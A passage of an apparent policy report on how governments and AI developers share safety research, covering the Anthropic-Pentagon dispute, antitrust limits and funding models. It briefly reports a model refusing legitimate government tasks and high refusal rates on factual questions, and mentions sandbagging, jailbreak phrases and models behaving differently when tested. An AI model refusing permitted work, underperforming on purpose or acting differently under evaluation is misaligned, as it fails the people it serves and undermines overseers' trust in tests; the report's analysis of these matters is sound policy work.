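The two sides can negotiate almost every term of an other transaction, including who owns inventions, so the agreement could also require a developer to let outside scientists study the prototype and publish what they find. In return, the Pentagon can offer the production contract without a second competition, provided the company won its prototype agreement in a competition and completes the work. Civilian agencies can use other transactions only if Congress has authorized them to.

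### Nearly free AI for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, made deals with AI companies in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. The companies presumably hoped that civil servants would get used to their products and agencies would later pay full price.

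These prices were a good deal for taxpayers but gave GSA little leverage. A company that is paid $1 loses almost nothing if the customer leaves, although it may care about future sales. The agencies become more dependent on the product as they build their work around it.

GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models before buying them. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026). USAi was free at first, but GSA has decided to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

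In 2026 CAISI agreed to help test the models on this platform, as announced in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. CAISI will choose benchmarks, explain what the results mean and try out models in real government work, according to MeriTalk. GSA said the aim was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

The arrangement could give CAISI's findings more practical effect, because developers are more likely to fix a flaw if 40 agencies will see it before choosing a product. But it also gives CAISI two jobs that can conflict. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model for safety research may worry that a bad result will reach its customers. CAISI could reduce this worry by sending GSA only results from models that are already on sale.

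### How much leverage the government has

Anthropic's expenses and operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 imply revenue of at least $16.9 billion for the quarter, or about $200 million every 26 hours. If the Pentagon spent its full $200 million evenly over two years, it would pay Anthropic $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 per cent of that revenue.

A developer will not accept a condition that costs more than the sale is worth to it. Suppose a developer expects a government contract to earn it $30 million a year in profit. It might agree to report security incidents or to let officials publish their test results, because neither would cost much. It would probably refuse to set aside $50 million worth of computing time for outside researchers, unless it expected much larger sales to follow.

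Government customers have nevertheless persuaded developers to accept much outside checking. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company's facilities for top secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it. Agreeing to publish some of the test results would add to public knowledge at little extra cost.

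The government can do far more damage by excluding a company than by ending one contract. Anthropic told the court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Many private companies sell to the government, and they may drop a supplier that the government has condemned. When the government condemned Anthropic in 2026, more than 100 of the company's business customers contacted it with concerns.

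### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system can select and attack a target by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" on a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

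Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. He issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to forbid a use that the law allows, because elected leaders, not software companies, answer to the public for military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company to ask for an exception, which would be hard to do in the middle of a battle. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might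 object to other such uses. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

The Pentagon also argued that it could not fully inspect the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a future version might refuse more, or behave in ways the military's tests did not reveal.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could learn about Americans from data the government can already collect. It offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if they could not agree. It also said it could not change or switch off a model the military had already installed, and the government later stopped relying on the claim that it could.

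### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the laws Hegseth had used had to be challenged separately. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. Less than a month later, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

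| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
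| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

The courts reached different conclusions partly because the laws are worded differently. An American supplier is easier to call a risk under a law about "any person" than under one about adversaries. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted.

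Lin relied heavily on what officials had said and done. The Pentagon's memorandum justifying the designation complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials wrote the memorandum after Hegseth had announced the designation, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after they had finished it. This is strong evidence that anger at Anthropic's public statements contributed to the designation.

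The appeals court put more weight on the Pentagon's practical problem. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and the disagreement over the military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Refusing to buy directly from Anthropic would not have solved this, because contractors could still build Claude into the systems they sold to the Pentagon.

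The evidence about refusals is less persuasive than it first appears. In the best-documented case, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the standard commercial version of Claude instead of the one made for national security work, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that safety training can interfere with legitimate government work, but it does not suggest that Anthropic intended sabotage.

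Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and by 2026 the Pentagon had agreed with eight companies to use their technology in classified settings. Michael said in September that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk despite Lin's ruling, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. It did not restore Hegseth's wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which Lin had found Hegseth had no power to impose.

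On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of supply chain risk and left contractors unsure what might count.

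The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018.

### Customer, research partner and overseer

The dispute was about military use, but it quickly affected agencies that had other reasons to work with Anthropic. NNSA, which had helped build the nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, so agencies could no longer compare it with rival models there. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed Anthropic's products from their systems.

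Some safety work continued. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access to it, and CAISI was still working with the company in May under an updated memorandum. Officials evidently wanted to know what the new model could do, whatever the Pentagon thought of Anthropic. But neither Anthropic nor CAISI could have counted on this cooperation in February, when the president's order applied to every agency. A university or small testing company that depended on a similar partnership might not have survived a pause of even a few months.

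The appeals court's reasoning also gives developers a reason to tell CAISI less about their models. The court treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as evidence that the model might fail the military. Developers use the same kind of training to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. If a developer tells CAISI in detail what its model will refuse to do, another department might use that information to exclude the company from contracts.

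The Pentagon could fairly reply that any buyer needs to know what a product will refuse to do. A soldier who relies on an AI system should not discover its limits during an operation. The two sides could list the model's known refusals in the contract and test for others before anyone uses it. The buyer could then reject the model or ask for a different version, and the developer would have a reason to be honest about its safety training.

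A government that depends on a product may also be too lenient with the company that makes it. The Pentagon called Anthropic a threat to national security but wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while it found a replacement. The NSA's conflict of interest as a judge of hacking models is also real, since news reports in April said it had begun using Mythos.

Using separate agreements and different officials for research and product sales would help somewhat. So would a clause like the one on government contracts in the British memorandum with Google DeepMind. But neither would have protected anyone from an order covering the whole US government.

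A law would offer better protection. Congress could amend the bill that would establish CAISI in statute to bar other agencies from excluding a developer from contracts because of what the developer tells CAISI. The Pentagon could still test the model itself and buy from another company.

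## Research shared among competing developers

Most of the arrangements described so far are between a government and a single developer. Developers can also share safety research with each other, so that they all learn from one company's mistake. But they compete for the same customers, and laws against collusion limit what they can agree to do together. A government can help by paying part of the cost, passing information between companies or changing those laws.

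### Why rivals might share, and why they hold back

Every frontier developer needs to know whether its models are sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), and if each developer works separately on how to detect it, the industry pays for the same research several times. Developers also face many of the same attackers, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. A serious accident at one company could lead to new laws for all of them.

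The benefits of some safety research are spread so widely that no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Suppose a sandbagging detector would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $20 million in total, but none of them would build it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead.

A developer would do even better by letting the other four pay and using the detector when they publish it. Economists call this free riding. If all five do this, nobody builds the detector. If a government paid half the cost, each share would fall to $1 million. Joining would be easier, but developers would still be tempted to stay out.

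Sharing research can also expose companies' secrets. A rival that tests an unreleased model learns what the model can do and perhaps when it will go on sale. A method for studying a model's internal workings may reveal how the developer built the model.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

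Felstead (2025) applied these rules to AI developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He thought courts would probably uphold most joint safety research, but that uncertainty could still discourage companies. The table sorts the main kinds of cooperation by their likely risk under US law.

| What the developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety findings for anyone to use | Very low | Each company acts alone |
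| Warn each other about attacks and security flaws | Low | The warnings need not mention prices or plans |
| Build a safety test together | Low | It is ordinary joint research |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Low to moderate | Testers may learn a rival's commercial plans |
| Exchange release dates or future prices | High | Rivals can use them to compete less |
| Agree to pause training or delay releases | High | It limits output |
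| Agree on a minimum price for safer models | Very high | It is price fixing |
| Agree that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers | Very high | It divides the market |

Pausing development is the hardest case because it could do a lot for safety but looks the most like collusion. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. They would resume once they had adequate precautions.

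Felstead found that the legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each decides independently to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A contract in which they all promise to stop is risky. If they share an outside auditor who tells them all when to stop, a court might apply the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not break antitrust law.

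A contract between companies to pause AI development could still violate antitrust law even if the motive was good. In the 1970s an American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Companies cannot decide for themselves that competition in their field is too dangerous, though Congress can.

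### Legal protection for joint research

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on research alone, and Congress extended it to production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Competitors remain subject to antitrust law, but courts must judge their joint research contracts case by case, under the rule of reason, and cannot treat them as illegal per se.

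Companies can get further protection by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must name the participants and describe the project's aims, and the government publishes a notice. Someone who wins an antitrust case can normally collect three times their loss, but after notification they can collect only the loss itself for conduct that the notice covers. The companies may also recover their legal fees if they win.

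Two developers that sign a contract to design and run safety tests would probably qualify. Engineers who swap results informally might not, because the rule on how courts judge joint ventures refers to making or performing a contract. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so it would not cover a promise to withhold a model that fails the tests.

Felstead suggested amending the Act to allow pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. But a company whose own model is late could invoke a safety concern to make its competitors wait, so an amendment would need to let someone with no product to sell decide whether a danger justifies a pause.

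### SEMATECH

The best-measured example of rivals sharing research with government support is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed in 1987. Japanese companies had overtaken them in memory chips, and the US government worried about depending on foreign suppliers for the chips in its weapons. The Pentagon, through DARPA, contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it.

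Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. This limited free riding among members, since none could join without paying. About half of the consortium's technical staff were on loan from member companies and took what they learned back to those companies.

SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but those methods were among their most valuable secrets. The consortium soon moved most of its effort to helping their equipment suppliers, because rivals could agree to improve a machine that all of them would buy. Some members were unhappy with the change, and Micron and LSI Logic left in the early 1990s. The head of Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller company outside the consortium, complained that taxpayers were helping his larger competitors.

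American chip makers regained the lead in world sales by 1993. SEMATECH's supporters gave it some of the credit, but a trade agreement with Japan, new Korean competitors and the success of Intel's processors also helped. The recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of what the consortium achieved.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tried to isolate SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending. They compared research spending as a share of sales at member and non-member chip companies before and after SEMATECH began, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry. They estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without SEMATECH. The government's $100 million a year did not make up for that reduction.

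Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what a consortium does. One is that it commits companies to research that helps the whole industry but that each would neglect alone, which should raise their spending. The other is that it lets them share results and stop repeating each other's work, which should lower it. The fall in spending supported the second explanation. It also weakened the case for federal money, because companies that save $300 million a year by cooperating have enough reason to pay for it themselves. SEMATECH's board decided in 1994 to give up federal funding, and the consortium continued after that funding ended in 1996.

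But a fall in spending does not prove that the companies only cut duplication. Suppose two developers each spend $10 million on the same experiment. If they run it once and share the result, they save $10 million and lose no knowledge. If each instead halves its budget because it expects the other to do the work, they also save $10 million, but both experiments may be too small to find anything. Their accounts would look the same in both cases. Irwin and Klenow also looked at members' productivity, profits and investment, but found no clear effect that would show which had happened. Membership was voluntary, so the companies that joined may also have had other reasons to spend less.

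Duplication is more valuable in safety research than it was in chip making. Two teams that test the same model by different methods may catch each other's errors, whereas teams that share one test will all miss the problems it can't detect. A consortium of AI developers could share tools and data while separate teams check the most important findings. Members could also promise to keep up their own safety spending, so that joint work adds to it.

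If such a consortium charged members one per cent of revenue, as SEMATECH did, Anthropic's fee for the third quarter of 2026 would be at least $169 million, about twice UK AISI's budget for a whole year. With SEMATECH's cap of $15 million a year, the fee would equal about two hours of the company's revenue.

### What developers share now

AI developers have nothing as large as SEMATECH. Their main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which runs the AI Safety Fund, publishes technical guidance and lets members exchange information privately. Its members are the four companies that started the fund, plus Amazon and Meta.

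In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one developer finds a phrase that makes its model ignore its safety training, it can warn the others before attackers try the phrase on their models. Sharing is voluntary. Felstead noted that very few details of how it works are public, so outsiders cannot tell how often members send warnings or whether anyone acts on them.

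In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including plans for terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

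These findings were mildly embarrassing for both companies, which makes the exercise more credible than most joint announcements. But the models were already on sale, and testing them before release would have given each developer time to fix the faults.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that usually favours light regulation, told regulators that legal uncertainty does the most harm by deterring companies from starting collaborations. It cited the 2025 exercise as a possible example. An article in Lawfare made a similar case and added that developers already have commercial reasons to neglect safety. The argument may be right, but trade secrecy would also explain why neither company in the exercise handed over an unreleased model. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety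 work than the debate suggests. A developer that blames antitrust law for not sharing its safety research should therefore be able to say what it would share if the law changed.

### The dispute over an exemption

This technical question became political on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress to give risk prevention time to catch up with AI's abilities. He asked the US government to arrange safety talks between developers, or at least to permit them through a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law.

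OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Yet OpenAI was also asking Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could be illegal (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, 2026).

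These positions are compatible. Companies can build tests and warn each other of dangers under existing law, as Altman suggested. Amodei also wanted them to slow down, and an agreement to do that carries much greater legal risk.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued on 18 September, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was that the other companies' leaders had publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also cited a July statement in which senior employees at several developers called for government support for a slowdown.

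The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the four companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and public statements of support for an idea may not be enough either. The case could still discourage cooperation, since defending an antitrust suit takes years and the plaintiffs' lawyers may demand the companies' private messages about safety.

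Politicians and officials were mostly hostile to an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

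Their suspicion is reasonable, because the leading developers would gain from a slowdown that cut their costs or kept smaller rivals from catching up, even if they also sincerely feared the technology. But this suspicion is a much weaker argument against letting developers warn each other about biological weapons, because such warnings restrict nobody's products.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities should get special legal protection. It published their views in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduced competition. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that antitrust officials had the authority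 or expertise to weigh safety against competition.

The Chamber chose the panel and did not report how many experts answered, so this was not a survey of the profession. It also asked about slowing down rather than sharing research, and the panel might have viewed sharing more favourably.

### Guidance or a new law

Developers had little antitrust guidance on joint research in 2026. The Justice Department and the FTC had published guidelines for collaboration between competitors in 2000, which presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. This presumption would seldom have helped frontier developers, because a project that most of them joined would leave too few outside. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. They were still revising them in July, according to the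 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Two free-market groups asked for help with AI in the consultation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wanted "safe harbors", or conduct the agencies would promise not to challenge, for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center listed safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that often benefit competition.

Without waiting for the new guidelines, developers can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the project. A letter about one test would be easier to write than rules for the whole industry. But neither a letter nor guidelines can stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

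Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law by statute, as it did in 2015 for those that exchange information about cyberattacks. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI. Their bill would let developers share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data from the developers' systems. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In September, however, Claims Journal wrote that any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing that year.

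*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported legislation of this kind so that antitrust law would not deter legitimate work on security risks. A narrow exemption for sharing information is easier to defend than a waiver that lets companies agree to slow development, because it covers the most urgent warnings and leaves each company free to compete. Congress could require developers to send CAISI the same warnings they send each other, which would make it harder to hide commercial talks in those exchanges.

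A government laboratory can also pass on warnings without a new law. CAISI and UK AISI examine several companies' models under separate agreements. If they found a flaw that affected all the models, they could describe it to every developer without naming the model where they first saw it. They would need each company's permission to share its confidential information, but they could get that permission when they sign the testing agreement. NIST's consortium is a poor place for such warnings because it has hundreds of members. The laboratory's involvement would not protect companies that used the laboratory to exchange release dates.

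### A single state-backed project

Some researchers have considered replacing competition at the frontier with one large government-led project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. They would pool money, chips, energy and staff to train the most advanced models at highly secure sites. The partners would begin with a pilot, invest more if it succeeded and gradually bring in the remaining frontier projects. Companies would share the profits. Allies would have a right to be consulted, but the US government would probably make the final decisions.

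Belfield argues that competitors cut corners on safety because they fear losing, so a project with a clear lead could take its time over testing. Several governments would also want to see the evidence before a risky decision, and could withdraw if it didn't satisfy them. He ranked the partnership against two alternatives, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Company projects | US government project | US-led allied project |
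|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are one researcher's judgement, and he acknowledged that experts disagree. The partnership's six good ranks matter little if its low feasibility keeps anyone from building it. One of his models was the F-35 fighter jet programme, which gave partner countries different levels of access depending on what they paid. That programme ran far over budget and behind schedule.

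Part of the case has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected frontier AI to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, too much for almost any company, but Anthropic's spending commitments have since reached that scale. Governments would now have to persuade rich companies to give up control of projects they can fund alone.

The most serious objection is that one project would concentrate power. Whoever controlled the only frontier models could use them against political opponents or other countries. Belfield thought including allies would make this less likely than under a purely American project. But allies have limited influence if the US government makes the final decisions, and its attempt in 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI shows how quickly allies could lose access. Scientists would also have no independent developer to check the project's results on a comparable model.

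A single project might also speed up AI development. It would end the race between American companies, but it would give their best researchers a shared supply of chips and could push China to move faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. The people running a project with that goal would be reluctant to wait for long safety tests.

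*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) took no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but set out how it could do so more safely. Staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power and whenever a dangerous ability appeared. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to start the next stage. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop it from training a new model.

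These controls address pace more directly than Belfield's hope that a project in the lead would be patient. They would work only if the board could say no to the president. After what happened to CAISI's director, Congress would have to make the board's members very hard to dismiss.

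## Which arrangement suits a developer richer than the government laboratory

Governments usually pay for research that the researchers could not otherwise afford. A frontier developer can afford almost any safety study, so a grant to one needs some other justification. The argument for using different arrangements has three steps:

1. A frontier developer is not short of money.
2. A public contribution changes the company's research only if it supplies something scarce or changes the company's incentives.
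3. Arrangements that exchange access, knowledge and independent judgment therefore suit such a developer better than grants.

The conclusion is broadly right, but both premises have exceptions, and the last step depends on what the government has to offer.

### Rich companies and poor safety teams

OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A $5 million grant would have covered 2 hours and 18 minutes of that spending. The same grant would fund a university group of ten for two and a half years, if each person costs $200,000 a year including equipment and overheads, or pay for five more people in that group for five years.

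Only some of OpenAI's research concerns safety. If the share were 1 per cent, the grant would still add only 2.6 per cent to the safety budget. Outsiders do not know the real share. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications, but this measures what companies choose to publish rather than what they spend. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

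A safety team can be short of resources inside a rich company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share.

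A government grant would not have solved this problem, because the shortage came from how managers divided the company's chips. A public promise that someone outside the company could check would have helped the team more.

Investors' money can also run out. OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic looks safer, since its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. At the end of September it had about twice as much money available as it had promised to spend in the following year. But it had also committed to spending about $447.5 billion before 2031. That averages $105 billion a year, and its revenue was running at $68 billion a year, so it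 has to keep growing to pay its bills.

If that growth stopped, research with no commercial use would be an obvious thing to cut, and a grant on the scale of CAISI's budget could not protect it. A government can prepare by asking for gifts in advance and by signing access agreements with the company as a whole, so that the agreements still hold if a particular team is disbanded. Pressure from new shareholders is a smaller worry at Anthropic, which told investors that its co-founders' holding company would have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and that a trust with no financial stake could choose most of the board.

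The first premise is false for small developers. A start-up with 20 employees may have a good idea for monitoring AI agents and no money to test it, much like the small energy companies in Howell's study. Governments should keep grants open to such companies. A limit on an applicant's total research spending would exclude the largest companies without excluding all commercial applicants.

### When public money changes what a company does

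Economists have tested the second premise in other industries. A programme in northern Italy invited companies to propose research projects and subsidised those that scored above a threshold. Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, studied it with the same cut-off method as Howell. Overall, the subsidised companies invested no more than the others. Small companies increased their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, but larger ones did not, presumably because they would have done the work anyway.

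Not all the evidence favours subsidising small companies. Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2023) found that public subsidies for investment created jobs more cheaply in large firms than in small ones. This is a reason not to assume that subsidies to big companies always fail. But it is weak evidence that a developer would do more safety research if a government paid for it, because creating jobs is a different goal from research and the large firms in the study were tiny compared with OpenAI.

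The conditions attached to a grant are a better reason to doubt the premise. A grant that required a developer to open a model to university teams might work even if the sum were trivial, because managers who already liked the idea could use the offer to persuade their colleagues.

Conditions are more powerful when the government attaches them to something the developer badly wants, such as intelligence about who is trying to steal its models. They can also turn into threats, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

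A public body can also change a developer's incentives without giving it anything. If testers will publish a summary of their findings, the developer has a reason to find and fix flaws first.

### What the government has to trade

The third step follows only if the government can offer something the developer cannot get elsewhere. Classified knowledge of weapons clearly qualifies. Independent judgment used to qualify, but private organisations now compete to provide it.

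In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, the kind of access an employee has. METR will publish its assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments of models since June, so a developer that wanted to convince the public its model was safe would have gained more from working with METR.

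An arrangement that suits a developer may be a poor deal for everyone else. Joining a committee, for instance, requires little of a company and makes it look responsible. The choice should therefore depend on what the public gets as well as on what the company will accept. Four imaginary projects show how much the best choice can vary.

### A test of weapons knowledge

A developer that wants to know whether its next model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs the knowledge of a weapons laboratory, because its own engineers cannot judge the model's answers. The best arrangement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets the developer pay for the laboratory's extra staff and protects its secrets.

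The laboratory should own the questions and keep them classified. Either side should be free to publish the error rate and a general description of the method, and the developer should give up its option on an exclusive licence. If the developer leaves, the laboratory should keep the test and be able to use it on other companies' models. The project adds a lot because the developer cannot lawfully do it alone.

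The second-best option is a memorandum under which each side pays its own costs. It would be better than a CRADA if the laboratory already had staff to spare and needed to start within weeks, since a CRADA can take months to negotiate. If every developer needed the same test, the government should pay for it, so that no single company influenced the design by paying first.

### Theory with no product in view

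Some mathematicians study how a person could check the work of a more knowledgeable AI system. The research might matter a great deal in ten years, but it will not improve next year's product. It needs people more than computers, so money is in short supply, and the ten-person university group is the right place to spend it.

A pooled fund best suits a developer that is richer than the government laboratory. Developers and governments both pay into it, a public body chooses the projects, and the researchers own and publish their results. Donors should pay before the competition starts, so that none can withdraw because it dislikes a winner. The fund probably leads to research that no company would have done, though philanthropists might have supported some of the mathematicians it funds.

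An ordinary public grant is the second choice. It would be the better choice if the donors insisted on scoring proposals or approving papers, or if their gifts were too irregular for a university to hire anyone safely. The choice would also change if the theory came to need experiments on a frontier model, because a fund cannot give researchers access to one.

### An independent test of an unreleased model

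When the developer is richer than the government laboratory, the scarce input is access to the model, ideally including early versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished version is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could already do harm there. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which can distort the results. The reasoning is sound, although Apollo Research has a commercial interest in it because it carries out such evaluations and offers a monitoring product.

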